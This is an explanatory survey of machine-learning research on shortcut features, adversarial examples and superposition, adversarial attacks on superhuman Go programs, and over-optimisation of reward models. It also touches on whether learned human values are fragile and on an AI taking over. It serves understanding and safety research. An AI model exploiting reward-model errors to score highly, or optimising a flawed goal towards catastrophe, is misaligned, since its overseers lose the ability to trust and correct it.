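They studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have published its training data. In about 250 of its training examples, the response rejects a question with a false premise, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned from these examples to reject some true premises in the same form. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Training new versions with fewer of the false-premise examples, or with more examples of true premises, reduced the error. In tests of three other shortcuts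 in Tülu 3, reinforcement learning and a related method strengthened some and weakened others, but generally did not eliminate them. Versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all used such shortcuts, the smallest most consistently.

Murray and colleagues also found a model that encodes the right answer without using it. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, an earlier small model from Anthropic, whether 5+8=13, it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials, but never did so when 2+5 was in brackets. They found this type of failure with an automated search, so these examples do not show how often it occurs in normal use. Adding Anthropic's published instructions for its Claude models, which normally accompany a user's question, made the failures much rarer.

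Reinforcement learning can also create a shortcut. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the ability to search the web and run Python code, then trained it on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. They added an irrelevant label resembling a web index number to every factual question. The trained model searched the web for 40.1 per cent of simple mathematics problems with the label and 0.9 per cent of the same problems without it. Its accuracy was almost the same in both cases, 83.0 and 84.4 per cent, so checking only the final answers would have missed the shortcut.

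In the reverse experiment, the researchers put code-related labels on the mathematics problems, but the model did not run much more code for factual questions. It had improved a great deal on factual questions during training but hardly at all on mathematics, and the researchers suspect that a model links a cue to a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. That fits gradient starvation only loosely, because the shortcut developed alongside a useful skill instead of replacing it. The needless searches fell almost to zero when the researchers penalised every tool call that a second model judged unnecessary.

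The features that affect a decision can also change without further training. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), language models predicted students' grades from information about their lives. Study hours correlated most strongly with grades, at 0.73. Without worked examples, the models gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep, stress and physical activity as they reasoned for longer, and their predictions got worse.

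## Adversarial examples and features that share dimensions

Image classifiers also rely on features that people can't see, which is one reason an attacker can change a network's answer without visibly changing the picture. An attacker who knows the network's weights can change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with handwritten digits. Stronger attacks repeat this step several times while keeping the total change below a limit.

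Many researchers had treated such attacks as exploiting flaws in the network, for example flaws that come from fitting accidents in the training pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks often exploit features that genuinely predict the right answer, in new pictures as well as old ones, but that a tiny change can reverse. For a task where the right answer y is +1 or −1, they treat a feature as a function f that turns an input x into a number. A feature is useful if

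average of y · f(x) > 0

and robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every input:

average of (lowest possible y · f(x + δ)) > 0

Suppose a faint stripe pattern has an average strength of 0.01 in pictures of cats (+1) and −0.01 in pictures of dogs (−1), with a standard deviation of 0.005. Its sign alone identifies the animal 97.7 per cent of the time. If an attacker can change its strength by 0.02, the average of y · f(x), the label times the strength, falls from 0.01 to −0.01. The feature is therefore useful but not robust, since it is easy to alter without being a weak predictor.

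### Two altered sets of photographs

Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first made a robust network through adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify pictures correctly even when they have been attacked. For each training photograph, they then took another at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer responded as it had to the original. They gave the adjusted picture the original's label. The features that the robust network uses now matched the label, while everything else in the picture came from a random photograph and carried no information about the label. They made a comparison set the same way using an ordinary network.

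The table shows how networks did on the original test photographs. The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to a picture's 3,072 numbers. An attack of size 0.5 spread evenly across the picture changes each number by about 0.9 per cent of its range.

| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
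| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, set made from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, set made from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images made ordinary training produce a much more robust network, so the vulnerability depends partly on which features the data contains. The table also shows both sudden and gradual failure. The ordinary network collapses under the smaller attack, while the adversarially trained one loses about 8 points under that attack and another 12 under the larger one.

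In another experiment, the team changed each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary network took it for a different class, then relabelled it as that class. In one version, the new class was always the next one on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and all the labels looked wrong to people. A new network trained on these pictures got 43.7 per cent of the original test photographs right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. If it had learned from them what cats look like to a person, it would have called ordinary photographs of cats deer and done very badly on the test. When the team chose the new classes at random, the new network got 63.3 per cent right. On photographs from ImageNet grouped into nine classes, the figures were 64.4 per cent when the new class was the next on the list and 87.9 per cent when it was random.

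Only the tiny alterations connected the pictures to their new labels in a way that could help on the original test, so the alterations must have contained features that also predict the class of an unaltered photograph. The experiment doesn't show how many features each alteration reversed, but the features that had predicted the right class in ordinary photographs now together predicted a wrong one.

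### Objections to the experiment

Gabriel Goh, who commented on the paper, showed that the random version could leak a little robust information, because the attack might slightly shift even visible features towards the new label. The version that turns every cat into a deer avoids this problem because its visible features consistently point to the wrong answer. Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was just learning to copy the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the result holds for networks with different designs, so the new network can't be copying weights. If it copies features, those features must be useful, as the team had claimed.

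In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some attacks exploit only the quirks of one network. Nakkiran searched for changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained from different random starting values. These changes fooled the intended network 98.6 per cent of the time. They fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for standard attacks. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with these attacks, and the resulting network got only 2.5 per cent of the original test photographs right.

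Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the training labels wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. The trained network had memorised the wrong labels, and changes of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test picture. It had been robust after a single pass through the training data, before it memorised those labels.

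Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Attacks that transfer between networks matter more for the weak-feature argument, because combining networks could average out their individual quirks but not a weakness they share, as with the twelve digit-recognition networks of Goodfellow and colleagues.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* treats transfer as evidence against random bugs, because different hastily written programs are unlikely to have the same bug. Knight and Leveson's experiment makes that less convincing, since their students' programs often failed on the same inputs. But those programs failed together because of something in the task, and Ilyas and colleagues likewise trace transfer to something in the data. They trained networks of five designs on the relabelled photographs. Attacks on the original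 network most often fooled the designs that learned most from these photographs.

These features may be useful only for a certain kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the features were of little use to models that learn from pictures without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts. They conclude that the features are "more like paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning shortcuts specific to one way of training. That makes the features less fundamental than the 2019 paper suggested, though classifiers trained with labels still rely on them.

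### Five features in two dimensions

Another explanation starts from how a network stores its features. A layer's activity is a vector, which is a list of numbers with one number for each dimension. Each feature has a direction, and the vector for an input is the sum of its active features' directions, each multiplied by how active that feature is. In a layer with two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a network that stores five features there has to let their directions overlap. This is called superposition.

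In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were active in most inputs, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was active in only 5 per cent of inputs, the networks kept all five and arranged their directions like the corners of a regular pentagon.

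To read feature j, the network measures how far the layer's arrow h points along that feature's direction v_j. If every direction has length 1 and a_i is the activity of feature i, the reading is

v_j · h = a_j + (sum over all other features i of a_i · (v_j · v_i))

The sum is interference, and v_j · v_i is the overlap between two directions. In the pentagon, the overlap is about 0.31 for neighbouring features and −0.81 for the others. Here are the readings for two inputs, with the features labelled A to E in order around the pentagon:

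| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| B and E | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.19 |

If the network ignores readings below 0.35, it handles the first input correctly. On the second, it detects A, which is absent, and misses both B and E. The arrows for B and E add up to the same arrow that A would produce at 62 per cent strength, so this layer alone cannot be used to distinguish B and E together from A at that strength.

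The arrangement works because such inputs are rare. If each feature is independently active in 5 per cent of inputs, B and E are active together in only one input in 400, but an attacker can choose such an input every time.

Larger layers have smaller overlaps between features but many more of them. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, positive or negative. An ordinary input with 20 fully active features then changes the reading of some other feature by about 0.14. Suppose an attacker instead activates 1,000 features, each at a strength of 0.1. If the features are chosen at random, their interference is typically about 0.1. If the attacker chooses only features that overlap positively with a target feature, the interference is about 2.5, more than twice what the target feature produces when it is fully active. The small effects add up as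 they did in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. A real attacker has less freedom, because they can only change the input and may be unable to activate the features separately.

Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition formed. They were reluctant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks superposition explains.

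### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether attacks exploit these overlaps. Each input in their artificial task contained numbers that counted as evidence for different classes, and the right answer was the class with the most total evidence. The researchers could recompute the right answer after an attack, so they knew whether the network had made a mistake or the attack had changed the class. The network had to pass the evidence through a bottleneck layer with fewer dimensions than classes, but it still got more than 95 per cent of ordinary inputs right.

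To change the answer from class s to class t, an attacker has to raise the score of t above that of s. Each score measures how far the arrow h points along a class direction w, so the gap between them is (w_t − w_s) · h. Changing input number i moves h along the direction v_i. For a given total size, the most effective attack changes each input number in proportion to

v_i · (w_t − w_s)

When class directions overlap, the attacker gains by altering evidence for unrelated classes as well as for s and t. If the directions were all at right angles to each other, only the evidence for s and t would matter.

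A standard search found attacks that closely matched those given by this formula. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. Close agreement is expected, because in a simple linear network the formula gives the best attack, which is what the search is designed to find.

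With one dimension for each class, the overlaps disappeared and none of 1,000 attacks produced a mistake. In a two-dimensional bottleneck, accuracy under attack fell from 75.8 per cent with four classes to 11.1 per cent with eight. A five-dimensional bottleneck with the same ratios of classes to dimensions did better, but its accuracy also fell, from 87.2 to 33.5 per cent.

Stevinson and colleagues then varied which pieces of evidence tended to occur together. For each kind of data, they trained networks from different random starting values, compared how the networks arranged their class directions, and tried attacks designed for one network on another. The similarity scores in the table are for six classes in two dimensions. A score of 1 would mean identical overlaps.

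| Evidence that tends to occur together | Similarity of arrangements | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Evidence for paired classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Evidence for neighbouring classes around a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Training tends to arrange features so that those that often occur together interfere least. If the data contains few patterns of features occurring together, many arrangements work equally well, and each network learns its own. If the patterns are strong, essentially one arrangement works best, though different networks may learn rotated versions of it. Rotation doesn't change how much the features overlap, so the same attack works on all of these networks, even though they share only their design and data.

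The team also trained vision transformers on photographs, with a bottleneck just before the final answer. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for bottlenecks of different widths. The match is the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the other eight classes. "Corrupted" photographs have blur, noise, simulated weather or similar damage. The attacks change each pixel value by at most 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

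| Dimensions | Match | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

In three other collections of photographs, the match also weakened as the bottleneck widened. The match could also be strong without a bottleneck. In that case, a stronger penalty on large weights, a common part of training, reduced the dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the match rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

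Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy under attack hardly changes with the width of the bottleneck, and conclude that the vulnerability does not come only from a lack of capacity. But the same results are hard to reconcile with their own explanation. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps predict little about the attacks, yet the attacks succeed almost as often as at other widths. Overlaps in earlier layers may be responsible, or something else may be. The researchers say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

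Not all networks arrange their class directions in the same way. When the team started from a transformer already trained on millions of photographs, it classified nearly all of CIFAR-10 correctly, and the class directions ended up in a different order each time. The other networks seem to share an arrangement because they confuse the same classes. This suggests that attacks might transfer less well between more accurate models, but the paper doesn't report a test of this.

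### What adversarial training does to superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip where features were stored in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

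In ResNet18, a real image classifier, researchers could test whether adversarial training reduces superposition, but not whether reducing superposition makes the network robust, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition there directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a layer's activity down into individual features and should do worse when more features overlap. The autoencoders worked better on ResNet18 networks with more adversarial training, so robustness appears to reduce superposition in ResNet18.

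Gorton and Lewis also counted the features the autoencoders detected. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary picture activated 126 on average, and a strong attack raised this to 351. A weaker attack that changed the picture in a single step barely increased the number. This is the most direct evidence here that one small change to an input can disturb many features inside a real classifier. However, the count depends on how well the autoencoders describe pictures unlike those they learned from.

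### Whether shared dimensions are a common cause

If a change to the input moves a layer's arrow by Δh, the reading of every feature i changes by

v_i · Δh

One movement therefore changes all the readings except those of features at right angles to it. The five readings in the pentagon depend on only two numbers, so their errors can't be independent. A layer with 512 dimensions may hold thousands of features, but a disturbance in that layer can vary in only 512 independent ways.

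That limit does little harm by itself, since 512 independent sources of error would be enough for a reliable majority. The danger is a disturbance that moves many readings towards the same wrong answer. A distributed code can therefore create the kind of common cause that step 3 of the weak-feature argument rules out, but we can't tell from the geometry how often ordinary inputs trigger it.

Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that an attacker chooses changes that cause errors, whereas natural changes aren't chosen for that purpose. In the transformer with ten dimensions, corruption lowered accuracy by 12 points and an attack lowered it by 75. Stevinson and colleagues also made 10,000 successful attacks on a version of CLIP, which was still right on 98 per cent of the same pictures when they added random noise instead. These results suggest that most disturbances don't line up with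 the overlaps between features. They are less reassuring about a machine that searches for high-scoring inputs, such as the imagined maximiser of smiles.

Adversarial training also helps, as the first table showed. It raised accuracy under the larger attack from zero to 70.9 per cent and lowered ordinary accuracy by only about 4 points. But according to Stevinson and colleagues, the improvement is largely limited to the type of attack used in training, and making models larger without such training helps only weakly. Their own transformers are small, but the results show that in 2026, changing each pixel by less than 1 per cent could still make an ordinarily trained image classifier lose most of its accuracy.

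Adversarial training fits poorly with Loosemore's expectation that adding useful evidence makes a network safer. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the training stops a network from relying on features that are useful but easy to reverse. If Elhage and colleagues are right about superposition, it also makes the network store fewer features. Either way, the network becomes safer by giving up useful evidence.

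People may have some of the same weaknesses. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people looked at adversarial pictures and chose the label they thought a computer would give each one. For most of the pictures, they did much better than chance. They must have noticed something that also influenced the machine, but this doesn't show that they would make the same mistakes themselves. If they did, that would only weaken Loosemore's use of human beings as his example of a stable system.

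## What happens when an optimiser searches for a concept's errors

A failure that almost never happens by chance can be easy to find by searching. In the earlier example of 101 detectors with independent errors, the majority was wrong on about one input in 77,000. Somebody who tried a thousand random inputs would probably see no mistakes, but a program that kept trying until it found one would need about 77,000 attempts on average. In the version where 1 per cent of inputs were hard for every detector, the program would need only about 100.

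Adding independent detectors makes blind search hopeless. With 1,001 of them, fewer than one input in 10^37 fools the majority. If the detectors all fail on the same inputs, the search still takes about 100 attempts, however many detectors there are. Independence would therefore protect a concept against blind search as well as chance errors, but it protects less against a search that uses the network's weights to choose each new input, as attacks on image classifiers do.

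An optimiser can find a concept's errors even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Suppose a program writes many candidate answers to a question and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. If one candidate in 10,000 is a bad answer that outscores every good one, the program will pick such an answer 1 per cent of the time when it chooses from 100 candidates, 63 per cent of the time from 10,000, and almost always from 100,000, although the scoring model is equally accurate in all three cases.

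### Whether human values are fragile

Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a future optimised for all but one of them could be worth almost nothing. A machine that had learned every human value except variety might repeat a single perfect experience for ever. If it had instead missed the value of consciousness, it might fill the universe with beings that seem to flourish but have no experiences.

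Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, questioned this in 2019. In the usual examples, a person writes down a list of values and forgets an item. Someone describing a face this way might forget to mention nostrils, but a network trained on many pictures of faces makes milder mistakes and usually learns a very face-like concept. Grace suggested that learned values might be slightly wrong in the same harmless way and could still lead to a wonderful future, if not the best possible one. She also thought that the danger depends heavily on an AI taking over suddenly. If its influence grows slowly, the outcome depends on whether people can correct its values faster than its influence grows.

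One reply was that "slightly wrong" has no fixed meaning. Two futures that seem nearly identical to people may be far apart in the network's representation, and vice versa. Adversarial examples show that this is possible. Defenders of learned concepts answered that image classifiers had been trained on only narrow collections of pictures, and that richer data would bring them much closer to the human concept of a tree. That seems plausible for trees but is harder to check for values, because people are much less reliable at recognising a good world than at recognising faces, which they do almost perfectly.

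A more important problem here with the comparison to faces is that a face generator normally produces typical faces, whereas an optimiser looks for whatever scores highest. When researchers adjust an image to excite part of a network as strongly as possible, with no other constraints, they often get noise and meaningless fine patterns. A concept can therefore work very well on typical cases and still give its highest score to something bizarre. This objection doesn't affect Grace's point about gradual correction, which doesn't require the highest-scoring case to be a good one.

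Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sets out the general argument for fragility in *An even deeper atheism*. A slightly wrong goal may agree closely with the right one within a limited range of options, but extreme optimisation searches a far larger range, where the two may stop agreeing. If they do, the option that scores highest on the wrong goal is no better, by the right goal, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little.

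Carlsmith does not think this proves that every goal has to be exactly right, because the argument doesn't establish when or why the agreement breaks down. He also points out that the argument applies to people, since it implies that two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness should regard each other's ideal universe as nearly worthless. If that seems wrong, the argument needs qualifying. Otherwise, the trouble comes largely from giving any single agent unlimited power, which human societies already try to avoid.

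*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which virtually any objective that judges an agent only by outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. It also proves that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. So the same flawed objective can be useful or disastrous, depending on how strongly the agent optimises for it.

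### Beating superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether an excellent learned judgement survives a search for its errors. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. The adversary trained by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs can easily beat the adversary.

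Its best-known trick is to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. Ordinary strong opponents rarely play this way, so KataGo's record against them did not reveal the weakness.

In 2024 Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested three defences. The first was a KataGo trained on hand-made positions of this type. For the second, they put another version through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and for the third they built a version on a vision transformer, a different kind of network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three programs. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring.

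This is strong evidence that a program can perform very well on average and still have a gross error that a search will find. It is weaker evidence about features, because we can't tell from win rates whether one bad feature or many features failing together made KataGo misjudge the ring. The same weakness appeared again in a different kind of network, which suggests that it comes from how these programs learn rather than from one particular set of weights.

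### Over-optimised reward models

Developers of language models run a similar search in ordinary training. They ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a reward model to predict these preferences by scoring each answer. Then they optimise the language model to produce answers that score highly. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the danger and is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

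In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores and measured how the true reward changed.

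They used two methods. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself. For both, they measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is zero if the optimised answers have the same probabilities as the original model's and grows as they move apart. For best-of-n it is

log n − (n−1)/n

which is about 3.6 for the best of 100 and 10 for the best of 60,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

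R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and his co-authors chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

In both formulas, the true reward rises at first, because a high score usually means a better answer, and then falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. In the best-of-n formula, the true reward returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the peak came when choosing the best of 100 answers, the true reward would return to its starting level when choosing the best of about five million. The average decline is therefore gradual, even though it is caused by a search for the reward model's mistakes. However, the average is over many prompts, and a smooth curve could hide abrupt changes in individual answers.

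Larger reward models and more training data both allowed more optimisation before the decline, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model had little effect on when the decline began.

The decline itself says something about the reward models' errors. Gao and colleagues show that if the score were the true reward plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves, selecting for a higher score would always raise the true reward. It would rise by less than the score, by the fraction

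variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

but it would never fall. Since it did fall, the errors must break one of these assumptions. Gao and his co-authors mainly blame answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were better in the training data, for example, a reward model may go on preferring length after extra length has stopped helping.

The same pattern appears in methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. A quadratic curve in d fits about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

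Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much additional comparisons help. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and they trained models with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They then used 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers each, to find the n that gave the highest true reward. That highest reward grew roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest model, the square-root curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, too close to tell which fits better, but growth in proportion to M explained only 57 per cent.

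The gain grows very slowly. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, optimising beyond a KL divergence of about log M cannot raise the best achievable reward, because the data contain too little information about which answers are best. That limit would apply even to a reward model whose features never failed together.

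### Ensembles of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should make each mistake harder to exploit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* on two summarisation tasks and a dialogue task. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then turned every language model into five reward models, again with different seeds, which made 25 reward models at each size.

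The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed much more about optimised answers. In the dialogue task and one of the summarisation tasks, two models from different pretraining runs picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Many of their errors were therefore not shared, and averaging the models can remove such errors.

In that summarisation task, the answer that a single large reward model scored highest beat the unoptimised answer 85.3 per cent of the time. Averaging five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3 per cent, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90 per cent, about a third fewer losses than with the single model. A larger reward model judged the answers, but it was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the other models' mistakes. Judging with a general language model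 not trained on those data revealed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

The errors that survived averaging were the ones that all the members had in common. Eisenstein and colleagues found several after reinforcement learning:

| What the optimised answers did | Compared with |
|---|---|
| About 50% of dialogue answers were lists | About 8% in the preference data |
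| Summaries of online posts doubled in length | Preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones |
| Summaries optimised for accuracy got shorter and left out numbers | Summaries before optimisation |

The third habit is easy to understand, since a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded it. Eisenstein and his co-authors suggest that optimisation moves answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same mistaken way. The models then agree, so a method that treats disagreement as a warning doesn't detect the error.

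Later designs mostly try to reduce the computing that ensembles need or to make their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that attach several scoring layers to one shared network, average the weights of differently trained models, or route each answer to specialised subnetworks. Sharing a network saves computing, but the results of Eisenstein and his colleagues suggest that it also reduces the independence that makes an ensemble useful. Even five separate pretraining runs did not make the models independent enough to remove their shared errors.

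### Light and heavy tails

The damage a search does also depends on how large the rarest errors are. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. People's heights have light tails, so nobody is ten times as tall as average. Share returns have heavy tails, so the gain or loss on a single day can exceed that of many ordinary days combined.

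Suppose half of the candidate answers are good and half are bad, and a good answer deserves one point more than a bad one. A reward model adds a random error to each score, independently of whether the answer is good. In the light-tailed case, the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the heavy-tailed case, the error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Its standard deviation is 0.87, so by that measure it is smaller than the light-tailed error. The table shows how often the highest-scoring answer is good.

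| Candidates | Light-tailed error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 81% |
| 100 | 94% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.4% | 51% |

To reach a score of u, a good answer needs an error of u − 1 and a bad one needs an error of u. Under the bell curve, the larger error is much less likely, and increasingly so as u grows. Good answers outnumber bad ones 12 to 1 at a score of 3 and about 245 to 1 at a score of 6. Under the heavy tail, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so a very high score provides almost no evidence about whether the answer is good. With ten candidates, the two reward models seem about equally trustworthy.

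*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then enough optimisation can raise the true reward to any level. If the error has sufficiently heavy tails, selecting for ever higher scores ends with a true reward no better than the starting average.

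They also show that a KL penalty, which developers add to keep a language model close to its original behaviour, may not help against heavy-tailed errors. The model can produce answers whose error is at least a huge number t with a probability of only c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, for any c, but the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. The model could thus get an arbitrarily high average score while its behaviour and the quality of its answers stay almost exactly the same.

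This last theorem needs no assumption about independence. In both columns of the table, the errors are independent of quality, so the damage comes only from the size of rare errors. The last column shows that heavy tails alone can make the true reward rise and then fall, so the decline that Gao and his colleagues saw does not prove that errors depend on quality. But independent errors never leave the chosen answer worse on average than a random one, so the errors must depend on quality if the true reward falls below its starting level, as both of Gao's formulas predict it will with enough optimisation.

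With a small change to the example, the optimiser usually picks a bad answer even without heavy tails. If both kinds of answer have bell-curve errors, but the standard deviation is 2 for bad answers and 1 for good ones, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is bad more than 99 per cent of the time.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random text sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. They also searched directly for sequences that the larger model would score highly. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They therefore suspect that dependence between error and quality explains the decline in the earlier experiments, perhaps because optimised answers activate undesirable features in the reward model. But they add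 that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, which would explain the decline without any dependence.

None of these experiments measured how features inside a reward model fail. The decline in true reward may come from dependence between error and quality or from heavy tails. The habits that survived averaging are evidence of correlation between whole models. The theorems about tails are relevant to the weak-feature argument, although they are not about correlation between features. If a score adds up many small, independent errors, its total error will have light tails. An enormous error then requires either one feature with a very large effect, which the argument's second step rules out, or a common cause that pushes many features in the same direction.

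The common cause can be very rare. Suppose a score depends on 10,000 features, and each adds an error of +0.01 or −0.01 with equal chances. If the errors are independent, their total has a standard deviation of 1 and exceeds 10 on about one input in 10^23. Now suppose that on one input in a million, a common cause makes every error positive, for a total of 100. The correlation between any two features' errors is then about one in a million, and distinguishing it from zero using a single pair would take almost four trillion inputs. A random sample of 30,000 inputs would miss the common cause 97 per cent of the time. But a search that keeps the highest-scoring of a million inputs will pick one of these cases 63 per cent of the time, and a search through ten million will do so almost every time.

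## How concepts inside language models behave in new contexts

Researchers can also look inside a language model to see whether its internal signals for a concept still work in a new context. As the model reads a text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, its activations, for every word or part of a word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists, for example to tell true statements from false ones. Its score is

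w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "true". The weights define a direction, like those of the features in the pentagon.

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Gorton and Lewis used on an image classifier, rewrites the same activations as a much longer list of perhaps 131,000 numbers. For a typical piece of text, only about a hundred of these are nonzero. Each number represents one feature, and researchers infer what it might mean from the texts that activate it most. They can then train a probe on a handful of these features instead of all the activations.

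A model can encode a concept without using it, as with the birds in Waterbirds. A probe or a sparse autoencoder shows only what the model encodes. To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers "steer" the model by adding the concept's direction to its activations or removing that direction, then check whether the model's behaviour changes.

An accurate probe may not detect the intended concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the feature responded mainly to punctuation. In their data, the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

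### A few sparse features or the whole vector

Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that use a few sparse features with probes that use the whole vector on 113 tasks, mainly using the language model Gemma-2-9B. For eight of the tasks, they also changed the test data, for instance by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. On the changed data, the sparse-feature probes often did worse than the whole-vector probes.

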